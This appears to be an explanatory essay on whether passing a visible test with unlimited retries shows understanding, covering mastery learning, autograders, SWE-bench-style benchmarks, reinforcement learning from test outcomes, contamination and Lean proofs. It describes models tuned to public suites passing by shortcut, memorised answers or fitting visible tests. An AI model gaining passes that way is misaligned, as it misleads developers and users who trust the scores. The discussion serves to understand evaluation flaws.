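# Unlimited retries against a visible test: whether passing shows understanding, in mastery learning and in AI models tuned on public test suites

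## Two kinds of practice against a checker

Mastery learning is a teaching method in which students must reach a set score on one unit of a course before they go on to the next. Those who fall short study the material again and take another test. Two American designs from 1968 shaped the method, and many university courses now use software loosely based on it. A student submits an answer or a program, finds out within seconds whether it passed, and tries again if it didn't, often as many times as needed.

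AI developers use a similar loop. They score language models on public collections of programming problems and train models on the results of automatic tests. They also build coding agents, models that edit files and run commands on their own and can run tests as they work.

In both settings, passing is meant to show an ability. A student who passes a subtraction quiz should be able to subtract other numbers, and a model that fixes the bugs in a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) should be able to fix bugs elsewhere. Repeated attempts can build that ability or produce a pass without it. The evidence on when each happens comes from decades of experiments on students and much more recent measurements of models.

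### The basic terms

*Mastery Learning Reconsidered* (1987), by the education researcher Robert Slavin, uses the example of a class learning to subtract two-digit numbers. Suppose the teacher sets ten problems and wants eight correct answers. The answer key is the *checker*, a procedure that returns pass or fail on submitted work. The *pass condition* is exactly what the checker requires, here eight answers that match the key. The *target skill* is the ability that a pass should certify, here subtracting any two-digit number from another, including pairs not on the quiz. If students can retake the same ten problems after seeing their marks, the quiz is a *visible test*, one whose content or results the solver can use while working. A *held-out test* would be ten new subtractions that the teacher doesn't show students until the unit is over.

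Suppose a programmer has to write a function that sorts a list of names alphabetically. The checker is a suite of unit tests, short programs that run the function on chosen lists and compare its output with the right answer. The pass condition is correct output on, say, twelve lists. The target skill is writing code that sorts any list a user supplies, including an empty one or one with repeated names. The twelve lists are a visible test if the programmer can run the function on them while writing it. A second set of lists that a reviewer tries only on the finished code is a held-out test.

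A test can be visible through its results even when the solver cannot read its code. *An Analysis of Programming Course Evaluations* (2021) describes Artemis, an autograder (software that marks student work automatically). Instructors store the tests where students cannot open them, but students immediately get a message for each failed test and can use it to revise their work.

### How a mastery course runs

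The educator Benjamin Bloom published "Learning for Mastery" in 1968. As Gutmann, Gladding and colleagues recount in *Mastery-style homework exercises in introductory physics courses* (2018), Bloom started from John Carroll's definition of aptitude as the time a person needs to master something. On that view, giving all students the same time will produce unequal learning, but giving each student enough time could bring nearly all of them to the same level.

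Thomas Guskey describes the sequence in *Lessons of Mastery Learning* (ASCD, 2010). A teacher divides the course into units of a week or two and teaches each one to the whole class. The students then take a *formative test*, which shows what each of them still has to learn. Slavin puts the usual passing criterion between 80 and 90% correct. Students below it get a *corrective*, which is tutoring, small-group work or other exercises on the points they missed. Guskey says the corrective should take a different approach from the original lesson, because repeating the same explanation more loudly and slowly seldom helps. After a class period or two, these students take a *parallel form*, a new test on the same content with somewhat different questions. Students who passed the first time do enrichment work in the meantime, and then the class moves on together.

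Slavin notes that some classes go through the cycle once and move on even if several students still fall short, while others repeat it until nearly everyone has passed. Students who pass late generally get the same A as those who pass early. Slavin also points out that the method's central promise is close to true by definition. Suppose half the class passes the subtraction quiz, and half of the remaining students pass after each round of correctives. Then 75% have passed after the second test and 87.5% after the third. Given enough time, a high pass rate follows from the rules, so it doesn't by itself show that the teaching was good.

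In *Good-bye, Teacher* (1968), the psychologist Fred Keller described the Personalized System of Instruction, a method that let students work at their own pace. It divided an introductory psychology course at Arizona State University into 30 units. For a typical reading unit, a student got an assignment and about 30 study questions, then came to a testing room when ready. The test had ten fill-in questions and one short essay question, and there was more than one version of it. A proctor, usually an undergraduate who had already done well in the course, marked it immediately with the student present.

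A student who made more than four errors failed immediately. If there were four or fewer, the proctor asked the student to defend each doubtful answer, and a student who could not had to study for at least 30 more minutes, with advice on what to read. Even a student with a perfect paper would probably have to explain one or two answers, partly to prove who had done the work. Failed tests did not count against the student. Keller's imaginary average student needed nearly two tests per unit for most of the course, and a real student might take 40 or 50 tests in a semester.

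So the classic designs did not offer endless retries on one visible test. Students who failed completed a corrective in Bloom's version, or studied further in Keller's, before retaking the test. The retake normally used another form, although Slavin's summary of Keller's method also allows for the same test again. Practice and final measurement were less clearly separated. Keller told students that the final examination, worth 25% of the grade, would consist largely of questions they had already answered on the unit tests. Such an examination measures how well students retained practised material more than how they would do on new questions.

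### What the software left out

Keller doubted that machines alone could individualise teaching, especially for the young. Universities still handed much of their marking to autograders, largely because they had so many students. *A Berkeley View of Teaching CS at Scale* (Lin, 2020) reports that the first two computer science courses at the University of California, Berkeley, serve nearly 2,900 students a term. *DOMtutor* (2026) uses "autograder" broadly, to mean a tool that marks an attempt at once and may let the student try again. The feedback can be just "incorrect", the number of failed tests, or a description of the case that broke the program.

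Berkeley's software lets students run a suite of tests on their own computers at any time. According to Lin, students began to rerun the tests after every edit and use the results to plan the next one. They got stuck less often and gained confidence, but Lin warns that they may also grow dependent on the feedback. Several courses tried limiting how many times students could run the tests within a set period. Another feature of the software locks each test until the student has worked out the expected output by hand, so students have to do some thinking before their first attempt.

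How much students retry depends on the course. *Teaching Python programming with automatic assessment and feedback provision* (2015) reports a training assignment that 87 students submitted four or more times, several of them ten or more. On another exercise, only the first submission counted towards the grade, so students could resubmit to learn but not to raise their mark, and 109 of 423 did.

An edit-and-rerun loop gives students the same tests on every try and doesn't require them to study in between. Gutmann and colleagues observe that most online physics homework systems similarly provide neither new versions for repeated attempts nor correctives. Their own system, for a course of about 500 students at the University of Illinois, had four versions of each set of about five questions and a narrated video solution for every question. But with a pool that small, parallel versions can become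 a visible test again. The versions repeated after the fourth, so students could game the system by studying the solutions to the first version, clicking quickly through the next three, and getting the first again on the fifth try with only the numbers changed.

### How a coding benchmark decides that a program is correct

Programming benchmarks for AI models also rely on automatic tests, and the most influential design takes its tests from real software projects. For *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests, or proposed code changes, from 12 popular Python projects. They selected those that the projects had accepted, that resolved a reported problem, and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests on the code before and after each fix, and kept only the pull requests for which at least one test failed before and passed after. This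 left 2,294 tasks.

The before-and-after comparison shows that a test responds to the repair, because both runs use the same test files and only the rest of the change differs. A model receives the problem description and the old code, and writes a patch. The graders apply the patch and run the tests that should now pass, plus a median of 51 others that check whether existing functions still work. The model gets credit only if all of them pass. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey, gives essentially the same rule, and later benchmarks have extended the design to other programming languages and to problems that involve images.

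"Correct" here means passing a particular set of tests. According to figures from Jimenez and colleagues, about 60% of the tasks have only one test that distinguishes the broken code from the repaired code. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) therefore calls a passing patch "plausible", a term from the literature on automated program repair that leaves open whether the patch is right.

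The pass condition can also require more than the task does. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from the company's audit of a 500-task subset that human experts had screened. The tests for one task import a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a working fix that uses any other function name fails. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, searched another benchmark for such hidden requirements and found that 25 of its 98 graded milestones had a test that depended on a name or file path the solver could neither read nor infer.

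### Reinforcement learning from test outcomes

The same tests can also be used for training. In reinforcement learning from test outcomes, a developer gives the model a problem and has it write several solutions, say eight. The checker returns 1 for each pass and 0 for each fail. If two of the eight pass, the average is 0.25. A simple version of the method subtracts this average from each result, so passing solutions score +0.75 and failing ones −0.25. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make text like the passing solutions more likely and text like the failing ones less likely. The process repeats over many problems.

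If all eight solutions fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Partial credit helps because a solution that passes 60 of 100 tests can earn more than one that passes 10. *ProgramBench Vetted*, from the company Vetto, recommends tasks with many separate checks for this reason. The adjustment depends only on the score, so training reinforces a solution that passes by luck or by a shortcut as much as a sound one. It takes experiments to find out whether the training still builds an ability that carries over to new problems.

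### Three ways to tune a model on a public test suite

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports that the best models' scores on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, OpenAI then audited the benchmark, judged roughly 30% of its tasks to be flawed, and withdrew its endorsement. If that share holds for the public tasks, about 70% of them are sound, so a score of 80.3% must include some passes on flawed tasks. Such a rise can reflect better programming, but a model can also become tuned to the suite itself, in three different ways.

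**Selection by score.** A developer makes many versions of a model or agent, with different training data, settings or instructions, runs each on the public suite, and keeps the one that scores best. The tests may be hidden from the model while it works, but the developer sees the results and uses them to choose what to try next. Developers have a strong motive to do this because, as Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, AI companies promote new models by their benchmark scores and customers use those scores to decide what to buy. With enough versions, one will come out ahead partly because it happened to suit those particular problems, and its score on the public suite doesn't show how much of its lead would remain on new problems that test the same skill.

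**Tests in the training data.** *Contamination* is the presence of test questions or their answers in the material a model learned from. It can happen unintentionally, since the projects behind SWE-bench and their repairs are public. To avoid it, Jimenez and colleagues trained their own models on tasks from 37 other projects. OpenAI probed three models from three companies and found that each could reproduce either the original human repair or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. On one task whose tests required an unstated parameter, GPT-5.2 recalled from the software's release notes that a later version had introduced it. Near copies of benchmark tasks cause the same problem, as does reinforcement learning on the tasks themselves. A pass may then come from memory, so it doesn't establish that the model can solve an equally hard problem whose solution it has never seen.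 Some benchmarks withhold problems to test this. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) released 24 of its 100 tasks and withheld the other 76.

**Rerunning visible tests during the work.** An agent writes code, runs the available tests, reads the failures, edits the code and runs the tests again, much as Lin's students do. This changes the program but not the model's weights. SWE-bench prevents this for its grading tests by hiding them from the model, but in everyday software work a project's tests usually sit beside the code, where the agent can run them. Each round can remove a real mistake, but it can also fit the program more closely to the cases in the suite while other inputs still break it. Evaluating the finished program therefore requires tests of the same specification that the agent could not run. The difference between the program's scores on the visible tests and on these held-out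 tests is the *visible-to-held-out gap*.

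## What a pass is evidence of

A pass can support a claim about the work, such as that this program sorts lists correctly, and a claim about the solver, such as that this programmer or model can write programs that sort lists correctly. Either claim can be true without the other. A student who copies a friend's program hands in correct work but shows nothing about their own ability, and a good programmer who makes a slip hands in wrong work.

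Software teams write unit tests to check code. A team that needs a sorting function doesn't much care who wrote it or how many drafts it took, as long as it sorts. A teacher sets a mastery quiz to learn about the student and has no other use for the answers. SWE-bench and similar benchmarks use tests of code to judge the model that wrote it. The share of the model's patches that pass serves as an estimate of how well it repairs software in general.

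A *false pass* is a pass given to incorrect work or to a solver who lacks the target skill. For example, a sorting program that crashes only on empty lists will pass a suite of twelve lists if none of them is empty. Rerunning the suite on the same program won't change the result, but retries make a false pass more likely because each one normally brings a new program or set of answers that could pass falsely.

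### How retries weaken a pass

Suppose a solver without the skill has probability p of passing on any one try. The chance of failing n independent tries in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one pass is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.2, that chance rises from 20% with one try to 36% with two, 67% with five and 89% with ten.

Bertola (2024), in *Retake opportunities, pass probabilities and preparation for exams*, derives the same formula and compares a student who keeps retaking an exam to someone who rejects a positive COVID test and keeps testing until one comes back negative. The stopping rule causes the problem because students who pass by luck don't sit the exam again, so bad luck on a later try can't cancel out their good luck.

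A teacher or employer wants to know how likely it is that a solver who passed has the skill. That depends partly on what share of solvers had the skill to begin with. Suppose 500 of 1,000 solvers have it, and that on any one try a skilled solver passes with probability 0.9 and an unskilled solver with probability 0.2.

With one try, 450 skilled and 100 unskilled solvers pass. So 450 of the 550 passes, or 82%, go to skilled solvers.

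With up to five tries and no learning in between, practically all 500 skilled solvers pass, but so do 336 (67%) of the unskilled, so only 60% of the 836 passes go to skilled solvers. With unlimited tries everyone eventually passes, and a pass gives the teacher no information beyond what was known at the start, that 50% of the solvers are skilled. Huynh (1990), in *Error Rates in Competency Testing When Test Retaking Is Permitted*, obtained the same limit under fairly general conditions, with the chance of wrongly failing a competent person going to zero and the chance of passing an incompetent one going to one.

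Studying between tries changes the result. Suppose unskilled solvers study after each failure and have a 50% chance of acquiring the skill each time. After the first try, 50 skilled and 400 unskilled solvers have failed. Half of the 400 acquire the skill, so 250 skilled and 200 unskilled solvers take the second try, and 225 skilled and 40 unskilled solvers pass. That leaves 25 skilled and 160 unskilled solvers, and after more study there are 105 skilled and 80 unskilled. About 95 skilled and 16 unskilled solvers pass on the third try, 38 and 6 on the fourth, and 15 and 3 on the fifth. Over all five tries, 823 of the 988 solvers who pass (83%) have the skill when they pass, slightly higher than with a single try.

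The number of tries a solver needed is also evidence of whether they are skilled. If solvers don't learn between tries, an average of only 5 of the original 500 skilled solvers fail the first two, compared with 320 of the unskilled. On the third try, an average of 4.5 of those skilled solvers and 64 of the unskilled pass, so only about 7% of those who first pass on that try are skilled. If solvers study between tries, the figure is 86%.

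| Try on which the solver first passes | Share with the skill, no learning between tries | Share with the skill, study after each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 82% |
| 2 | 36% | 85% |
| 3 | 7% | 86% |
| 4 | 1% | 86% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 86% |

A certificate that records only the pass omits how many tries it took. But a third-try pass can be a good or bad sign, depending on whether people learn between tries, and they don't always. *Resitting a high-stakes postgraduate medical examination on multiple occasions* (McManus and Ludka, 2012) found real improvement up to at least the tenth attempt at one medical exam. In contrast, *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Granting Multiple Tries* (2014) found that students' chance of solving an online homework problem stayed about the same across later tries.

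The example also treats p as fixed, but retakes can change it. In Bertola's mathematical model, students choose how much to prepare, and extra chances generally lead them to prepare less. If they can study more after failing, their best plan is to attempt the exam early with little preparation, because some will pass by luck and the rest can study later. Only students with a very low chance of passing may prepare more before their first attempt, because extra chances make their effort more likely to lead to a pass. Bertola had in mind Italian universities, where a 1938 law limited students to one retake a year until 1989. The University of Turin must now hold at least eight exam sessions a year.

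The size of p depends on the test and on how far the solver is from the skill. McManus and Ludka discuss Cha Sa-Soon, a 68-year-old South Korean woman who passed the written driving test on her 950th attempt. The test had 40 multiple-choice questions and a pass mark of 60%. If each question had four options, someone guessing at random would pass fewer than one sitting in 100,000 and have less than a 1% chance of passing in 950 sittings. Her scores had also gradually risen. On a long test, then, retries do little for people who know nothing, but they help people just below the pass mark, whose result depends on which questions come up. McManus and Ludka imagine two candidates who each know a different one of two diseases. The candidate whose disease is on the exam passes, and the other passes when the questions change.

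### Many tries by one model

AI researchers call the chance of at least one success in k tries *pass@k*. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) applies the formula above to AI agents and cautions that pass@k describes repeated sampling from a model as it stands. It doesn't predict or limit how well the model will do after further training. A run of failures also doesn't prove that the model can't solve a problem, since the true chance of success may just be small.

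Allowing many tries per problem can make a weak solver look strong. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) describes a mathematics test set that had only 30 different answers. With 8,192 tries per problem, a model got every problem right at least once. A program that picked one of the 30 answers at random would have a 97% chance of getting a given problem right within 100 tries.

Models with the same average pass rate can also have very different abilities. *Beyond Pass@k* compares two models that both pass 50% of single tries, but only one improves with more tries. That happens if the first has a 50% chance on each problem, while the second always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Five tries would raise the first model to 97% and leave the second at 50%. The retry formula therefore needs a separate p for each problem, and applying it to the average p gives the wrong answer.

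*Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, shows that which model ranks higher can depend on the measure. In one setting, two models attempted each of 25 tasks eight times. A Gemini model from Google passed 19 tasks at least once but none all eight times. An Opus model from Anthropic passed 17 at least once and 6 all eight times. Gemini is ahead if one success in eight is enough, but Opus is ahead if the bank needs the task done correctly on every run. One success is enough only if someone has a checker they can trust to identify the correct result among the eight.

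### A checker that cannot pass a false proof

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write statements and proofs so precisely that a small core program, the kernel, can check every step. The kernel is *sound*, meaning that, barring a bug or an added false assumption, it accepts a proof only if the proof establishes the formal statement. A unit-test suite is an incomplete checker by comparison, because it tries only some inputs.

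More retries don't make a sound proof checker any more likely to accept a false statement. Each attempt has probability p = 0 of passing, so the probability that at least one of n attempts passes, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, is also zero for any n. If a model writes 999 failed proofs and the checker accepts the thousandth, the theorem is as firmly established as if the first had passed.

A pass after many tries does not show that the model can reliably prove similar theorems. If it succeeds about once in 1,000 tries, it has roughly a 0.1% chance of proving an equally hard theorem on a single try. A user who can run another 1,000 tries would have a 63% chance, and might reasonably accept that because Lean rejects every invalid proof. A student with the same ability, given one try in a closed-book exam, would almost certainly fail.

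A proof may also use a different method from the one a teacher wants. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) explains that Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal. Euclid proved Proposition I.6, about triangles, by contradiction, but Lean also accepts a short proof by symmetry that uses none of his steps. The short proof is valid, but it isn't evidence that the solver can follow Euclid's argument.

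The larger gap is between the formal statement and the theorem someone had in mind. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." In a faithful version, the set contains some point x where the function is at least as high as at every other point y. A careless translator could write instead that for every point y there is some point x where the function is at least as high as at y. This is trivially true of any function, because x can be the same point as y. Lean would accept a one-line proof, and a reader who saw only the theorem's name might think the solver had proved the real result. Another faulty version is false because it omits the condition that the set contains at least one point.

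Such errors are common when software translates the statements. In a pilot study for *The Faithfulness Gap*, 19% of the statements that an advanced translation system produced from graduate-level analysis differed from the original meaning in at least one way. Some errors come from Lean's conventions. Its natural numbers go no lower than 0, so subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0. In *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of open problems written in Lean, mistakes about how Lean represents numbers and operations, which it classes as "semantic", account for 103 of the recorded translation errors, about 35%.

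In *AI4SLT* (2026), a project that used AI agents to formalise statistical learning theory in Lean, a sound checker helped expose three false statements that had passed several rounds of AI review. The agent kept failing to prove them and restructured the proofs more and more drastically, until a human found counterexamples. The project now recommends that people review each statement before anyone tries to prove it, and again if the proof keeps failing. A formal statement that is true but doesn't match the intended claim is harder to notice, because the proof goes through. *FaithSieve* (2026), a system for grading mathematical proofs, therefore counts a Lean proof as strong evidence only if the formal statement matches the original claim and covers the same step of the argument.

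### Where to set the pass mark when people can resit

Most examiners have no sound checker and must decide how much luck to tolerate. *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components* (Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger, 2015) estimated the effect of retakes at Heidelberg's medical faculty. To get credit for a group of subjects, students had to pass two written exams and a practical one, each of which they could retake twice. From the scores of 147 students, the paper estimated that 2.3% fell short of the minimum in at least one part. Without retakes, 17% of those who fell short would pass anyway. With retakes, more than half would pass, assuming that nobody learned in between.

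Retakes also protected competent students, reducing the share of them who failed from 3.5% to 0.2%. Because nearly everyone at Heidelberg was competent, a pass remained good evidence of competence. By the study's figures, about 1.3% of students who got credit with retakes allowed would lack the minimum, compared with 0.4% without them. Failure became much stronger evidence that a student lacked the minimum, which was true of 36% of those who failed without retakes and 83% of those who used up all their chances. Möltner and colleagues call the retake analysis theoretical because students who fail normally study before they try again.

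Retries make even the pass rate ambiguous, because it can be counted per person or per attempt. In *A Short Note on the Relationship Between Pass Rate and Multiple Attempts*, Cheng and Liu (2016) derived formulas for how it changes when nobody's ability does. As more attempts are allowed, the share of people who pass rises, but the share of attempts that pass falls because the people who keep coming back are mostly the weaker ones. In the example of 1,000 solvers without learning, 55% pass on one try. With up to five tries, 84% of the people pass, but only 37% of the attempts do.

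One remedy is to raise the pass mark for each retake. McManus and Ludka argue for this on the ground that luck helps candidates a little more with every attempt, starting with the second. They find no reason in probability theory to treat luck as harmless up to, say, the sixth attempt and unacceptable at the seventh, as a fixed limit does. Most people who pass a resit do so on the second or third attempt anyway, so such a limit wouldn't affect them. Similarly, among the 1,000 solvers, cutting the maximum from five tries to four would prevent only 41 of the 336 false passes.

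However, a higher mark also fails more strong students. Suppose a quiz has ten questions, and a weak student gets each one right with probability 0.6 and a strong student with probability 0.9. With a pass mark of eight, the weak student passes 17% of the time and the strong one 93%. If the pass mark on the retake is nine, the chances fall to 5% and 74%. So the rule stops most of the lucky passes but also fails about a quarter of the strong students who had bad luck the first time. McManus and Ludka also suggest a Bayesian version, in which the pass mark depends on all of a candidate's earlier scores, so that somebody who failed badly has to do better next time than somebody who just missed. They admit that it would be difficult to run.

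Another remedy is to make everyone who passes take one more test, with new questions and no retakes. In the five-try example without learning, 60% of those who passed had the skill. If they all take a further test of the same difficulty, 87% of those who pass it will have the skill. The extra test works because most of those who first passed by luck will fail it, but it also turns away one skilled solver in ten. Möltner and colleagues propose something similar for exams that few people fail. Everyone takes an ordinary exam with a high pass mark, and those who score below it take a second exam with questions chosen to separate people near the minimum standard.

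### What licensing bodies do

Many licensing bodies limit the number of attempts. Since July 2021, the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) has allowed candidates at most four attempts at each of its parts, called Steps. USMLE says it set the limit to protect the integrity of the exam and to match the limits that most state medical boards already had. Its governing committee also saw figures showing that people who needed more than four attempts rarely went on to finish the exams, get a training post and obtain a licence. According to the Georgia Composite Medical Board (2021), the only exception is one extra attempt at the explicit request of a licensing authority.

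Those figures show that the limit excludes few future doctors, but not that those few would have been unsafe. D'Eon and Kleinheksel (2022) objected in *The Sky Should Be the Limit* that the limits won't reduce disciplinary actions among graduates of American and Canadian medical schools.

The British exam that McManus and Ludka studied, for membership of the Royal Colleges of Physicians, has had no limit on attempts since 1999, and one candidate took 35 attempts to pass all three parts. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, worried that unlimited attempts gave too little assurance of patient safety and consulted on a maximum of six. In 2011 it concluded that it had neither the evidence nor enough agreement to impose a limit.

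A permanent limit on retries can also be challenged in court. McManus and Ludka cite a case from the US state of Georgia about teachers who had failed an assessment six times. The judge called a lifetime presumption that they were unfit "arbitrary and capricious", because no further education, training or experience could make them eligible again.

Requiring further training before another attempt avoids that objection and resembles the corrective in a mastery course. Health Education England's *Likelihood of examination success relating to exam re-sits* treats a better result after such training as evidence that the doctor has really improved. According to the report, some unsafe doctors might get through this way, but they would probably be few compared with those who passed wrongly at the first sitting. Similarly, in the example with study after each failure, 100 of the 165 unskilled solvers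 who pass within five tries do so on the first.

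## Learning or merely trying again

If solvers study after each failure, a pass on the third try shows understanding about as well as a pass on the first, but if they only try again, it is mostly luck. To find out which is happening, a teacher can check whether the chance of passing, among those who haven't passed yet, rises from one try to the next.

Rolling a die is an example of trying again without learning. Someone who needs a six has a one-in-six chance on the first roll and the same chance on the tenth, after nine failures. A student who works out why an answer was wrong should have a better chance on the next attempt.

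The comparison can mislead in either direction. Suppose a student guesses on a five-option multiple-choice question and crosses off each option the checker rejects. The chance of success rises with each try, from 20% to 25%, 33%, 50% and finally 100%, even if the student learns nothing about the subject.

A flat or falling success rate can also hide real learning, because students tend to solve the easy problems first. Suppose students have a 60% chance per try on half the problems and a 10% chance on the other half, and learn nothing between tries. Among the problems still unsolved, the success rate falls from 35% on the first try to 25%, 18% and 14% on the next three. To keep the rate at 35% on the second try, students would have to raise their chance on the hard problems from 10% to 24%.

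### Four semesters of physics homework

The physicist Gerd Kortemeyer made this comparison in *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Granting Multiple Tries*, using data from a large introductory mechanics course. Students had over 200 homework problems a semester, mostly numerical ones, such as how much work it takes to push a 150-kilogram box up a slope. Each student got different numbers. The software immediately told them whether an answer was right, and extra tries carried no penalty. Over four semesters, the instructors set different limits on the number of tries.

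| | Limit of 10 tries | Limit of 12 tries | Limit of 20 tries | Limit of 99 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems that students solved | 98.0% | 96.2% | 97.0% | 91.8% |
| Problems that students abandoned | 1.6% | 3.4% | 2.9% | 8.2% |
| Problems on which students used up their tries | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Weight of homework in the course grade | 20% | 25% | 20% | 20% |

After the first try or two, the number of problems students solved on each further try shrank by a nearly constant percentage. In the 99-try semester, it fell by about 28% per try over the first 20 tries, and the number of problems students abandoned fell by about 23%. Kortemeyer concluded that students had the same chance of solving a problem on each later try, so they weren't learning from their failures. The two declines together imply a roughly constant chance of success that drifts slightly downwards. That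 chance isn't simply 28%, because solving and giving up both reduce the number of problems still open.

For two of the semesters, Kortemeyer also split the students into halves by exam score. The stronger half solved more problems and abandoned fewer, but the difference arose on the first tries. On later tries, the two halves followed much the same curve.

Blind guessing can't explain these results, since a numerical problem has unlimited possible answers. Kortemeyer had watched students in help rooms put numbers into one formula after another on a calculator. When the answer was wrong, they had no written derivation to check, so they started over. He also suspected that students with many tries take each one less seriously. He called having no limit "definitely a mistake" and recommended a limit of about ten tries.

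The data don't fully support that advice. Instructors and textbooks changed between semesters, so something other than the limit could explain why the 99-try class solved fewer problems. The other three semesters show no clear trend, and the class with 20 tries solved slightly more than the class with 12. The study also used exam scores only to sort students into halves, so it didn't measure what they learned from the homework.

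The pooling problem also affects the finding of a constant chance of success. If the easy cases dropped out first, students must have improved somewhat on the hard ones to keep the overall rate steady. But if students gave up on the problems they were least likely to solve, the success rate on the rest would make them look better than they were. The pooled counts don't show which effect was larger.

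Kortemeyer (2018), in *Extending Item Response Theory to Online Homework*, compared homework with exams in a class of 256 students, who had up to 99 tries at each numerical problem. He estimated each student's ability separately from the homework and from the exams. On a scale from 0 for no agreement to 1 for perfect agreement, the two sets of estimates scored 0.64 when he counted every problem a student eventually solved and 0.67 when he counted only first tries. Eventually solving homework problems was therefore only a moderate guide to exam performance, and counting only first tries was barely better.

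One reason is that students who know they have many tries often waste the first. Kortemeyer reports that they guess on about half of first tries and on 25 to 35% of later ones. In the first quarter of the semester, when students probably guessed and copied less, the agreement between first tries and exams was higher, at 0.72. In favour of retries, he also found that problems separated strong students from weak ones better when he counted later successes as well, which suggests that good students stand out partly by their persistence.

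### Gaming a tutor

Some students use retries to avoid the work. *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* (Baker, Corbett and colleagues, 2004) studied 70 pupils aged about 12 to 14 who were learning to draw scatterplots with tutoring software. The software checked each step and gave hints on request. Some pupils did what the paper calls "gaming the system". They typed 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on until the software accepted a number, or kept asking for hints until it gave them the answer.

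Observers watched each pupil for 20 seconds at a time, about eight times on average. The pupils took a test on drawing a scatterplot before and after the two lessons with the software. Each pupil got one of two nearly equivalent exercises before the lessons and the other after, so the final test used data they had not yet seen.

Pupils spent only about 3% of their time gaming, but those who did it more scored lower on the final test, with a correlation of −0.38. Chatting took up 11% of their time, and its correlation with scores was weaker, at −0.19, and could have been due to chance. If gaming lowered scores only by wasting time, chatting should have lowered them more.

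The eight pupils who gamed most scored 44% on the final test, compared with 78% for pupils the observers never saw gaming. But the eight had also started much lower, at 8% against 49%. Baker and colleagues therefore compared them with 24 pupils who had started equally low and never gamed, and who scored 68%. With so few pupils, a gap of this size could arise by chance about one time in ten.

The eight still improved by 36 points, so they learned something despite gaming. The study doesn't prove that gaming caused the gap, since the pupils chose to game and may have done so because the lesson was already going badly. According to *Effect of Gamification on Gamers*, gaming is associated more with frustration than with a general lack of interest, and it predicts lower state test scores and college enrolment. These findings could mean that gaming is a harmful habit or that it is a sign of wider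 trouble at school.

### What autograder policies change

Programming teachers worry about a similar habit. Baniassad, Zamprogno and colleagues (2021) complain in *Stop the (Autograder) Insanity* that students who keep tweaking and resubmitting are "learning the grader, not learning the concepts". Courses have tried limits, waiting times and penalties to stop this. The six studies described here show how these rules change the way students work and the marks they get, but none measured the effect on a later exam taken without the autograder, so they leave open how much students can do alone.

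*Effect of Automated Instantaneous Feedback, Unlimited Submission Attempts, and Optional Exercises* (Lubarda, Phan and colleagues, 2023) describes a programming course for about 300 students at the University of California, San Diego. Students got instant feedback and unlimited submissions on homework and optional exercises, and about three quarters averaged above 95% on the homework. They had the same help on the exams, so even the final exam doesn't show what they could do without it.

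The course had no comparison group with fewer tries. Students who did more of the optional exercises got higher exam scores, but the link disappeared once Lubarda and colleagues took earlier grades into account, because students with better grades did more of the exercises. In a survey that only 32 of 105 students answered, respondents overall neither agreed nor disagreed that the system led them to guess and check instead of understanding the problem. Most thought it helped them find gaps in their knowledge and made others less tempted to look for solutions online.

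*Auto-grader Feedback Utilization and Its Impacts* (Zhang, Burte and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing whether students learn between tries. It followed 199 students at five American community colleges through a Python course that allowed unlimited submissions before the deadline. Each submission's feedback was on its own web page, so the researchers could see whether a student had opened it. After a submission that earned less than full marks, the next one scored higher 38.5% of the time if the student had opened the feedback and 33.8% of the time if not.

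The feedback may have helped, but the difference is small, and the students chose when to read it. They may have opened it more often when they were trying harder. The statistical test also treated every submission as independent, although each student made 66 on average, so the result is less certain than its p-value of 0.006 suggests. A higher score on one task also doesn't necessarily mean that a student will start the next one better.

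*A Comparison of Immediate and Scheduled Feedback in Introductory Programming Projects* (Leinonen, Denny and Whalley, 2022) compares two years of a course with over 900 students each. In 2019, students who handed in early got feedback at two fixed dates before the final deadline. In 2020, students got feedback immediately, but only in the last five days, and every submission of a task after the second carried a penalty of 10% of the task's marks. The average project mark was practically the same in both years, at 86.8% in 2019 and 88.7% in 2020.

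The fixed dates seemed to suit weaker students. In 2019, among students who had failed the first half of the course, those who submitted by one of the early dates averaged about 70% on the project, while those who submitted only at the end averaged 40%. But students who start early differ in other ways from those who don't. The two years also had different projects, and the pandemic disrupted the second.

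Butler and Herman (2023), in *First Try, No (Autograder) Warm Up*, compared a waiting time with a penalty in a computer architecture course. In the first semester, students could submit once every 12 hours. In the next, they had two submissions for full credit, and each further one was worth less. First submissions were correct significantly more often under the penalty in 7 of the 16 assignment parts compared. In one part, the share of correct first submissions rose from 53% to 76%.

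This is good evidence that students took more care before submitting, but not that they became better programmers, since a student who can resubmit in 12 hours for full credit has reason to hand in a rough draft. Before the semester began, two thirds of those surveyed said they would prefer the waiting time, many because it gave them more chances to use the autograder.

Baniassad and colleagues taught software engineering at the University of British Columbia, where pairs of students built a project that an autograder checked with 42 tests. In 2020 they introduced a permanent penalty equal to half of every drop in a pair's score except the largest. A penalized drop from 89 to 87, for example, limited the pair's final score to 99.

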